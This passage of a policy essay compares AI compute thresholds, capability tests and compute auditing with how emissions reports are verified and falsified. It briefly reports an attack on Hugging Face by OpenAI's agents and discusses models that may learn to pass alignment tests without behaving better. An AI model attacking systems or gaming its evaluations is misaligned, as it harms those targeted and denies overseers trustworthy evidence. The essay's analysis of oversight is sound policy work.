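After three years at the middle rate, a developer could match the original model with less than a twentieth of the compute, and the law would not apply. A developer that stayed just under the threshold could by then build a model that would have taken about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP when lawmakers set the threshold.

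The 10^26 threshold dates from President Biden's order of October 2023. AB 1 would cut it to 10^25, as Mowshowitz notes. At the middle rate of progress, that cut offsets about 27 months, but Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill 38 months after the order. On this estimate, the lower threshold would exempt some models as capable as those the original would have covered in 2023. At the slowest rate in the table, the cut would offset almost four years, so the new threshold would be stricter than the original.

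These rates are averages, and a developer's own gain may depend on its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the transformer's advantage grows with the scale of training. In the formula above, this is a change in α rather than A. A small developer may therefore have gained much less than 2.8-fold a year, and no single conversion rate would be right for every developer.

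Carbon accountants face a milder version of this problem. When the US EPA revised its warming factor for methane, the reported warming from each tonne of the gas rose by 12 percent. At the middle rate, the compute needed for a given capability changes by that much in about six weeks.

### Capability that training compute misses

A developer can also obtain capability from a model that already has it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists several techniques besides distillation. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a sparse one. The resulting model keeps much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision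 in March 2026.

Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they do much of their computing when they answer a question. Giving a released model a thousand times as much compute per answer may let it solve problems it could not solve before, but its training compute stays the same.

### Earlier objections and what lawmakers did about them

Critics made most of these points before any American state had a frontier AI law. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold. Hooker pointed to Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, had outperformed within a year. By the six-operation formula, Falcon 180B took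 about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. But the bill allowed its thresholds to change. It initially set them at 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million, and required a state agency to replace the compute figure from 2027. If the agency missed the date, the original definition would have stayed in force. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year.

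SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 figure and has no such mechanism. An early draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer so that the law would keep up with technology, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis says legislators responded to the bill's opponents by removing that power and excluding every model below the compute threshold. These changes made the law depend more heavily on the threshold and made the threshold harder to revise.

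The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, mainly objects that the Biden administration's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations will soon cover too many models. No model on the market had passed the threshold when the administration chose it, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already covers too little. He said in December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less compute than that, yet Anthropic's models were among the most capable in the world that year. If he counted compute as SB 53 does, most of those models would fall outside the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model, although Anthropic could still do so voluntarily.

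The complaints are compatible because a threshold can serve two purposes that require moving it in opposite directions. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow. At fourfold growth a year, a threshold of 10^26 would need to reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years. If the threshold is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 over the same period, at the middle rate of progress. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 1,400, and a threshold between them would serve neither purpose.

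California's November 2026 review relied less on a threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such standards would still apply as methods improved, but they would also cover companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk, which the Center for Data Innovation calls a compliance tax. AB 1 nonetheless keeps a compute threshold.

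### The case for publishing compute anyway

Training compute can be worth knowing even if it is a poor test of who needs regulating. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an essay for the research site Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that AI companies should have to publish the compute used to train their models because it would show what is driving progress. Models improve because developers use more compute and because they use it better, and the two face different limits. More compute requires chips from a handful of factories, along with data centres, power plants and grid connections that can take years to build. Better methods require none of these, so progress that came mainly from them could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

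The argument depends on the same change that makes compute unreliable as a threshold, which is that better methods get more capability from the same compute. Suppose a developer's new model performs as well as the old methods would have with 16 times the compute of its previous model. Better methods account for a twofold gain if the developer used eight times as much compute, and an eightfold gain if it used twice as much. Anyone can test the finished model, but only the developer knows how much compute it used.

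Outsiders cannot reliably estimate the missing figures. Bachler and colleagues report that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If an estimate of 10^26 were off by a factor of 30, the true figure could be as low as about 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, or as high as 3 × 10^27. In the example above, an error a quarter of that size would reverse the conclusion about what drove the improvement.

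McCandlish's statement therefore strengthens the case for disclosure but weakens the case for the threshold. It suggests that a leading developer made most of its 2026 models without exceptionally large training runs, which an outsider could not have established from the models' test scores. But it gives only an upper limit for most of the models. Models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP would both fall under that limit, yet they would support very different estimates of how fast methods are improving. Disclosing each model's total, with the counting rules used, would settle which estimate to use.

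Publication would not perfectly separate the two sources of growth. Better data, distillation and extra computing per answer would all appear as better methods, though some of them use compute that a training total leaves out. A developer that used a year's worth of chip time on failed experiments before finding an efficient technique would report a small training run and an impressive result. Readers would also need to know how the company allocated its compute to see that its progress still depended on having many chips.

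### Time horizons and tests that age

If compute is an unreliable sign of capability, regulators could ask developers to report capability itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed one of the best-known measures of capability on a single scale, the time horizon. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on many of them. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

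The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person. A model may finish them in minutes, and it may fail at a short task of a kind METR did not include. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent cut the horizons in the 2025 study to about a fifth of their length.

Unlike ordinary test scores, a scale based on human time keeps its meaning when the tests change, so METR can add harder tasks and continue the same series.

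METR's time-horizon measure still has the problem of ageing tests. The best model in the 2025 study had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in a collection, it fails too rarely to show at what task length its success rate drops. Similarly, if one model scores 98 on a test of 100 questions and its successor scores 99, the difference is smaller than the random error of either score, even if the successor is far more capable. Adding longer tasks solves this for a time, but METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

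Tests can also become unreliable before models master them. Questions spread online and end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without having the ability being tested. Keeping questions secret slows this down but makes the results harder for others to check.

### How hard the tester tries

A capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out what a model can do. A model may fail at a hacking task when it has only a text prompt, then succeed once the tester gives it a web browser, a way to run code and time to correct its mistakes.

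Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Most of the improvements raised test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. An early test done with little effort could therefore miss as much capability as a developer gains from over a year of progress in methods at the middle rate above.

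Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing an attack and each attempt is independent, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to most office work, but the ten-attempt figure matters to an attacker who can easily keep trying.

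A capability score shows only what the tester managed to get from the model, so the true capability could always be higher. A developer has reason to try hard for a high score when it wants to advertise a model, and less reason when a high score would bring restrictions. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power allowed for each answer, or at least require developers to state them. For a similar reason, the EU ETS fixes each site's monitoring method before the year begins, although a fuel meter's reading does not depend on how hard the operator looks for emissions.

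### Safety claims that nobody can check

Regulators want capability scores to help them judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer can control it, but the available claims about danger and control are much less precise than the scores. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to concentrate on verification because AI companies make few structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra is discussing the risk of losing control of AI systems, not scores on capability tests.

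Companies publish results from tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour or merely taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company ran a test and reported the score correctly, readers would still not know whether the model was safe.

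Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy practices that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether an evaluator had done a competent job. Some of the evidence would have to stay private to protect companies' intellectual property. METR tried to follow this approach when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It published its methods but not its prompts or code.

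The argument is persuasive for claims about risk, but it does not justify delaying checks on compute. A developer can report the total compute for a training run as one number, with a written rule for counting it, and an outsider can compare that number with chip records. Standard capability tests can be checked only partly. An auditor can check how a developer ran a test, but how much danger the score indicates remains a matter of scientific argument.

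### OpenAI's measure and Anthropic's

In late 2026 the two leading American developers began publishing data on how fast their models were improving. They disagreed on the unit of measurement and on the level at which companies should slow down, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026).

InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that the whole industry measure capability by perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. If a model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better prediction lowers it. Perplexity changes smoothly, so it can keep showing improvement where a test cannot because the model already answers every question correctly. It also does not depend on how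 skilfully anyone prompts the model.

Two companies would still need to agree on how to measure how well a model predicts text. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another splits it into 200 larger tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher perplexity, because reconstructing the text from its predictions takes about 717 bits, compared with 750 for the first. Dividing the bits by the number of characters removes this problem.

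The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI published its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), using its internal code as the text. Private code is unlikely to have leaked into training data, but rivals cannot run their models on it. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That change would be easier to interpret alongside the compute used to train each model, since either larger training runs or better methods could lower the loss.

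Anthropic's September 2026 measurements cover the pace of AI development inside a laboratory and how the laboratory divides its compute. In November an outside group concluded that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Unlike perplexity, which describes a finished model, development pace describes the organisation that builds it. Measuring pace could give earlier warning that AI systems were speeding up their own improvement, but it depends more on judgement, because a company has to decide what counts as a year's worth of progress.

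The disagreement would matter in practice if a rule used either measure. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. InfoQ reports that the company's wait applies to models that advance the frontier of capability, and the proposed one to models that are markedly more capable. Both waits require someone to decide which models qualify. Perplexity mainly reflects the first stage of training, so it might show no improvement if a developer used reinforcement learning to make an existing base model much better at hacking. A hacking test would detect that change but could miss a general advance that had not yet produced a new skill.

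### Carbon practices that suit a drifting proxy

Carbon regulators revise their conversion factors on set dates and state which version a report uses. A compute threshold should also carry a date, because a threshold of 10^26 operations reflects a judgement about 2023 models that may not hold for later ones. The version in force when a training run begins could apply to the resulting model, so developers would know their duties before they commit chips to the run.

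Indexing the threshold to algorithmic progress, as SB 1047 indexed its dollar amounts to inflation, could soon make it badly wrong, because economists measure prices much more precisely than anyone has measured algorithmic progress. After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table above give thresholds 25 times apart. A scheduled review can use new evidence, provided that somebody has the power to act on it. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself and may cite better algorithms or hardware as the reason. SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment, but changing the number then needs a new law.

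Using several measures protects against the failure of any one of them. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the compute threshold can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to theirs. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, also combines an adjustable compute threshold with a capability test. These designs keep the advantage that developers can estimate compute before training, and they allow the classification to be corrected once the model can be tested.

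The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have a federal agency write a definition based on capabilities. That would remove the mismatch between the number of operations and the danger, but it would lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives. It would also depend on tests that go out of date and are run with uneven effort. A capability definition makes more sense as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

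The GHG Protocol also requires companies to report each greenhouse gas separately in tonnes, as well as the combined total, so a reader can apply a newer conversion factor to an old report. AI developers should similarly report the operations they performed, and put any adjustment for better methods on a separate line. Several developers and researchers prefer to discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the operations by that adjustment. If a company published only that figure, a later correction to the efficiency estimate would make its earlier reports unusable. Readers also couldn't tell whether an increase came from more chips or better methods, and the number is worth publishing because it lets them make that distinction.

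## What independent measurements found when set against reported figures

A company or agency can follow every accounting rule and still publish a wrong emissions figure. To find the error, someone has to measure the emissions independently. Scientists have done this for methane and sulphur dioxide, using aircraft, satellites and instruments downwind of industrial sites. Outsiders have much less evidence to check a reported figure for training compute.

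### Methane from American oil and gas

Methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes from wells, tanks, pipelines and processing plants. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* explains that the US EPA estimates the national total from the bottom up, by extrapolating from measurements of particular activities and parts, such as valves and seals. The agency calculates this estimate itself, so an error in it does not mean that any company lied.

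*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) based its estimate on measurements of whole facilities instead of parts. Measurements taken just downwind of a site include everything that escapes from it, even from unlisted sources. Scaled up, they gave 13 million tonnes of methane for 2015, plus or minus about 2 million, compared with the US EPA's figure of 8.1 million. The EPA later lowered its figure, which widened the gap from about 60 to 70 percent, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

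Alvarez and colleagues also compared their method with estimates of regional emissions based on the extra methane in the air, measured mostly from aircraft. Across nine production areas that account for about 30 percent of US gas output, the two totals differed by 11 percent, well within the margin of error.

Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, combined data from 15 aerial campaigns with simulated emissions from leaks too small to see from the air. The campaigns covered six regions that produce 52 percent of the country's onshore oil and 29 percent of its gas. On average, methane equal to 2.95 percent of gas production escaped. The US EPA's estimate was 1.01 percent, according to New England News Collaborative (2024). The study's figures are given here as first published, and the team has since issued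 a correction.

The regional results ranged from 0.75 percent to 9.63 percent. In the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that the aircraft covered, the new estimates were equal to or lower than the US EPA's, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. Multiplying every official figure by three would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

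### Why calculations miss large leaks

In 11 of the 15 surveys that Sherwin and colleagues used, fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions.

Suppose a field has 1,000 sites. Of these, 990 each leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour, and the other 10 have faulty equipment and each leak 100 kilograms an hour. The field emits 1,990 kilograms an hour, and the faulty sites account for just over half. An engineer who measures 50 sites at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing every faulty one, in which case the estimate for the field would be 1,000 kilograms an hour. If the sample includes one faulty site, the estimate would be 2,980.

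Alvarez and colleagues argue that those errors do not cancel out over many samples, because the samples behind the inventory are not random. Large leaks from tanks are difficult and dangerous to measure up close. Crews also need an operator's permission to enter a site, and operators with clean sites may be more willing to give it. Workers may fix faults when they know a crew is coming. Alvarez and colleagues therefore relied mainly on downwind measurements made with little or no warning to operators.

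They also tested whether the US EPA's leak rates were out of date. An inventory of production sites that used newer measurements of individual parts came within about 10 percent of the agency's total, so they concluded that malfunctions were the more likely cause. Later research gives a larger role to ordinary equipment leaks at well sites and unintended emissions from storage tanks, so the causes are still partly disputed.

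Reported carbon dioxide emissions can also be too low. The first published version of *Measured Canadian oil sands CO2 emissions are higher than estimates* found from aircraft measurements that greenhouse gas emissions from the Canadian oil sands were 30 percent higher than industry reported, even though the companies had used recommended methods.

The methane error arose because gas can escape unrecorded, for example through a faulty hatch. This problem is mostly absent from compute reporting, because a developer's software assigns each job to particular chips and logs when it ran. A developer might mislabel a large training run but is unlikely to overlook one. However, a few runs can use much of the total compute, just as a few sources can emit much of the methane, so an auditor's sample should favour larger jobs, as Dean and Larsen's sample of published projects does.

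### Newer surveys by aircraft and satellite

In 2023, scientists flew an instrument called MethaneAIR over areas of 12 oil and gas basins that account for 70 percent of US onshore production. In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) estimate that oil and gas operations in those areas emit 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year. The US EPA's figure for the same areas is 1.6 million tonnes, about a fifth as much.

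Much of that gap comes from where the inventory places emissions. It attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to areas outside the survey, where only 30 percent of production takes place. Its onshore total is therefore 7.7 million tonnes, slightly less than the survey found in the surveyed areas alone. If the rest of the country emitted in proportion to its production, the true total would be about 11.3 million tonnes, or 1.5 times the inventory, which is close to the ratio Alvarez and colleagues found for 2015. On that estimate, the inventory understates the national total by about a third, but it is much less accurate as a guide to where inspectors should go.

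The survey has its own weaknesses. Each flight lasted about two hours, in daylight, and some basins were surveyed only once. The US EPA's regional figures are also for 2020, three years before the flights.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, launched a satellite called MethaneSAT in 2024 and lost contact with it about a year later. According to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, its data cover 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Emissions were on average 50 percent above official estimates, and four times the official estimates in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Rob Jackson, a Stanford scientist outside the project, noted that the first release gave no margin of error for each basin, and that the lost satellite can no longer track changes over time.

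The same group employs several of the scientists behind the Alvarez and MacKay studies, which might suggest a bias towards high figures. But MacKay and colleagues' results broadly agreed with estimates from other aircraft, satellites and ground stations, including many by unconnected teams. Canada has begun to use atmospheric measurements in its official inventory, which has considerably narrowed its gap between measured and reported emissions.

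### Smokestack monitors in China

The methane inventories rely on calculation. China's coal power stations offer a test of whether direct measurement at the source solves the problem. Instruments in their smokestacks record sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs, and the stations must upload the hourly readings to public websites.

In July 2014 China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for existing coal power plants. The maximum concentration fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which are densely populated and badly polluted. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' monitors with readings from a NASA satellite. They chose 35 of 256 plants in four provinces, each with at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres,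 so that the satellite readings would mostly reflect that plant's emissions.

| Area | New limit | Fall recorded by plants' monitors | Fall recorded by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 mg/m³ | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | 51% | Close to zero |

The percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so 51 percent means an ordinary fall of about 40 percent. The satellite should show a smaller fall than the monitors because it also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. That could explain the difference in the first row but not in the second. The isolated plants had about the same share of local capacity in both groups, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for nearby factories. When they repeated the overall comparison with a made-up deadline a year later, they found no similar drop.

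Karplus and colleagues, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol*, suggest that pressure to comply may have led managers to falsify or omit readings. The evidence is suggestive, since it comes from few plants and nobody inspected the monitors. Selective omission fits the readings better than wholesale forgery, because the monitors in key regions also showed plants breaking the new limit about half the time, and a manager free to invent readings would have had no reason to report that.

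Satellite measurements sometimes agree with official Chinese figures. In *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, de Foy, Lu and Streets (2016) tracked nitrogen dioxide over 18 pollution hotspots for 11 years and found good agreement with the government's yearly inventories, which were available up to 2014.

An AI developer would face similar pressure under SB 27's cap on self-improvement research if its own staff kept the usage records and complying meant delaying a model. Inspectors should therefore look most closely at developers that report figures just under a limit.

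### Falsified coal samples

China opened a national carbon market in July 2021, starting with power stations. A plant has to buy allowances if it emits more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than a benchmark permits. Its reported emissions depend partly on the carbon content of its coal, which a laboratory measures from samples.

A small change in the measured carbon content of coal is worth a lot of money. A plant that burns a million tonnes of coal containing 60 percent carbon emits about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a false test puts the carbon content at 54 percent, the plant underreports its emissions by about 220,000 tonnes.

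In March 2022 China's environment ministry accused four service companies of falsifying data or failing to check it. According to S&P Global (2022), the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou knew that some clients had not kept their monthly coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and advised them to prepare fake ones. It also altered test reports and promised in its contracts to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. The laboratory Liaoning Dongmei accepted samples in batches and then issued separate monthly reports with false dates.

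The other two companies, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, were supposed to catch such problems. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the verification reports had not done the work. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "walked around" and took photographs on site visits, and the company claimed to have checked original test records that did not exist. SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that forged documents had deceived it. The other companies did not respond to S&P Global.

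Inspectors found the fraud through visits and paperwork. Reports against Zhongtan Nengtou had appeared by July 2021, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) describes how the ministry sent out 31 teams from October to December to check companies' emissions reports. The evidence the ministry published included several sets of production records and coal tests for the same project, with different values. The cases prove that fraud took place but don't show how common it was.

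### Which checks catch error and which catch fraud

An auditor who recalculates a figure from the reporter's own records will catch arithmetic errors, but not a leak missing from the records or a plausible but false coal test result. Finding an honest error in a method requires a measurement that does not use that method. To detect a forged input, an auditor needs original samples, documents from other parties, surprise visits or an employee willing to talk.

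An outside measurement can reveal a gap without showing whether anyone caused it deliberately, though the pattern of gaps gives some indication. An honest mistake in a leak rate should not be larger where the law is strictest, so a gap that appears only under the toughest limits, as with the Chinese monitors, deserves an investigation. Outside measurements also miss errors below a certain size. A satellite would probably not have detected a 10 percent understatement of one power station's carbon dioxide, which is why the ministry needed people on site.

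Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list several ways to verify training compute. Comparing two estimation methods would mainly catch honest errors, because a deceptive developer could supply false inputs to both. Whistleblower protection is meant to address deception, and monitoring large computing clusters could reveal undeclared training runs.

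The coal cases also show why evidence must be preserved when the work happens. A plant that has thrown away its coal cannot test it two years later. A developer's job logs are far cheaper to store than coal but also easier to rewrite, so an inspector would want a copy that was made on the day of the job and that the developer could not alter.

### What outsiders can see of AI computing

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about how much computing power exists. A few firms design and make most advanced chips, so their sales figures put an upper bound on how many anyone can own. Data centres are large, with conspicuous cooling equipment and power lines, and satellites can photograph them during construction.

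| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips of each type exist | Where they are and who uses them |
| Satellite images | The size of a site and when it was built | Which chips are inside |
| Power supply and use | Roughly how many chips can run, and how busy they are | What the chips are calculating |
| A cloud company's records | How many GPU-hours a customer used | What the customer did with them |

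Suppose an analyst finds that a site can draw 140 megawatts, and assumes that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site could then hold 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is enough for three training runs at SB 53's threshold or about thirty at the EU's. The site would perform the same number of operations if it spent all 90 days answering customers' questions at the same utilisation instead of training models.

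A data centre's electricity use may hint at what its chips are doing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, thousands of chips paused and resumed together, and the site's power use could swing by tens of megawatts. An observer with access to the meter might recognise a large training run from such swings. But the swings strain the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them out, which would hide the pattern.

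### Estimates for individual models

Epoch AI estimates training compute for individual models from whatever their developers disclose and indirect evidence. Bachler and colleagues warn of errors of 30-fold or more, far larger than those in the methane inventories, which were off by factors of about 1.5 to 5, depending on the area.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models in the data set have no estimate of training compute, and that most of these are frontier models. No developer had directly reported the compute for any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models, and for almost all of those from the past year, researchers could not make even a crude estimate. Outside estimates are therefore scarcest for the models that regulators most want to know about.

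Outside estimates can also be too high. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues made an early estimate of the emissions from developing a language model. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues recalculated it with Google's own data and got a figure 88 times lower. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting, attributes the difference to Google's efficient data centres, its choice of chips and its cleaner electricity.

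The 2021 paper gave more weight to a misunderstanding of what Google had run. Google had run an automated search for a better model design, using a small stand-in model for most of it. The outside estimate assumed a full-sized model, which made it about 19 times too high even for an average organisation. Efficient equipment and cleaner power explained the remaining factor of almost five. Cleaner electricity doesn't affect an operation count, but a mistake about which job ran would distort an estimate of training compute as badly as an estimate of emissions.

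Google had an interest in a lower figure, and the correction depended on data that only it held. Still, overestimates are not unusual. The white paper cites research that found laboratory benchmarks overstate by 4 to 20 times the energy models use to answer questions, because they leave out the savings from serving many customers at once. A company whose emissions look too high has a reason to publish better data, but a developer has no such reason if its training compute looks too low and the true figure would bring extra duties.

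### Whether compute has an equivalent of the satellite

Satellites can check methane reports because they can measure the regulated gas itself after it leaves the site. A data centre gives off heat, which indicates roughly how much computing is going on but not its purpose. Outside observation could therefore perhaps check reports of total capacity. If a developer's report accounted for 60,000 chips at a site that seemed to hold 100,000, an inspector would know to ask about the rest. But SB 27's limits depend on how compute is allocated, which no outside instrument can yet measure.

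Researchers have proposed building the check into the hardware. A chip, or a device attached to it, would keep a record of the chip's work that the operator could not change. An inspector could compare this record with the developer's report, and might rerun a small part of the declared work to see whether the result matches. Some designs would keep the model and its data hidden from the inspector.

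Such a device would sit on the developer's premises, so it would be more like a smokestack monitor than a satellite. Its readings would be only as trustworthy as its protection against tampering, and inspectors would still need outside estimates of capacity to find chips without one. Even with a perfect record of the arithmetic, inspectors could not tell from it whether a job counted as safety research.

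## Auditors: what they check, and experiments on who pays them

When no instrument can confirm a figure in a company's carbon report, auditors, whom the EU calls verifiers, go through the company's records and judge whether they support it. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on whether this arrangement distorts the results comes from western India, where researchers changed it for a random half of the industrial plants they studied.

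### How an emissions audit works

An auditor first agrees with the client on the criteria, meaning the rules the report must follow, such as the GHG Protocol or a monitoring plan that a public authority has approved. The auditor judges only whether the report meets these criteria, so a company that follows loose rules can get a clean opinion on an uninformative report.

The auditor then sets a materiality level, the size of error that could change a reader's decision. In the EU ETS it is 5 percent of reported emissions for sites that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and 2 percent for larger ones. An auditor could approve a report of 400,000 tonnes that contained errors of almost 20,000 tonnes, unless the errors mattered for some other reason.

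Next the auditor works out where errors are most likely and samples records from those areas, such as fuel invoices, meter readings and laboratory tests. Tracing a reported figure back to an invoice can expose an invented entry, and tracing an invoice forward to the report can expose an omission. The auditor also recalculates emissions from the sampled records to catch mistakes in arithmetic or units.

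On a site visit, the auditor checks that the meters exist, that staff follow the approved procedures, and that the report includes every boiler. The client then corrects the errors found, and someone at the audit firm who took no part in the audit reviews the file. The firm can approve the report, approve it except for a stated problem, reject it, or state that it could not get enough evidence to decide.

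Most of these steps would work for compute, with job logs in place of fuel invoices, but the materiality level needs more care. Suppose a law capped self-improvement research at 30 percent of compute and a developer reported 29 percent. If that figure were 5 percent too low, the true share would be about 30.5 percent. An auditor using the EU's 5 percent level could therefore approve the report even though the developer had exceeded the cap.

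### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to readers. Auditors offer two levels, and the wording shows which one a company bought.

| Level | Typical work | Wording of the conclusion | Where carbon rules require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Questions to staff and comparisons with earlier years, with further tests where something looks wrong | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the report is materially misstated | The EU's sustainability directive; California's SB 253 at first |
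| Reasonable | Tests of records and internal controls, recalculation, site visits | "In our opinion", the report meets the criteria "in all material respects" | The EU ETS; SB 253 from 2030 for scopes 1 and 2 |

An auditor can truthfully give a limited-assurance conclusion after checking fairly little. If a power station forges its coal tests every year, comparing the results with the previous year's would reveal nothing odd. An auditor giving reasonable assurance should ask for the laboratory's original records, which might reveal the forgery, but even this level of assurance is not a guarantee.

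For compute reports, limited assurance would be weakest on the question that matters most, which is whether work is correctly labelled as safety or capabilities. If a developer labelled the same capabilities project as safety work every month, its figures would be steady and its staff would describe the project consistently, so neither would alert the auditor to the error.

### Standards and accreditation

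Standards bodies write the procedures that auditors follow. Engineering and certification firms commonly use ISO 14064-3, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for verifying greenhouse gas reports. Accountancy firms have used ISAE 3410, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2012. The board's newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers all kinds of sustainability reports and replaces ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

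None of these standards contains criteria for counting compute. An accountant could probably check a compute report under the board's general standard for non-financial information, ISAE 3000, but someone else would first have to write the rules for what belongs in each category.

The EU also controls who may verify emissions reports. Each member state has an accreditation body that assesses verifiers' competence and impartiality, observes some of their audits and can suspend their accreditation. A verifier needs accreditation for each industry it checks. But operators choose and pay their verifiers, so accreditation deals with incompetence better than with a verifier's wish to keep a client.

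### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The scheme looked strict on paper. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

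In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

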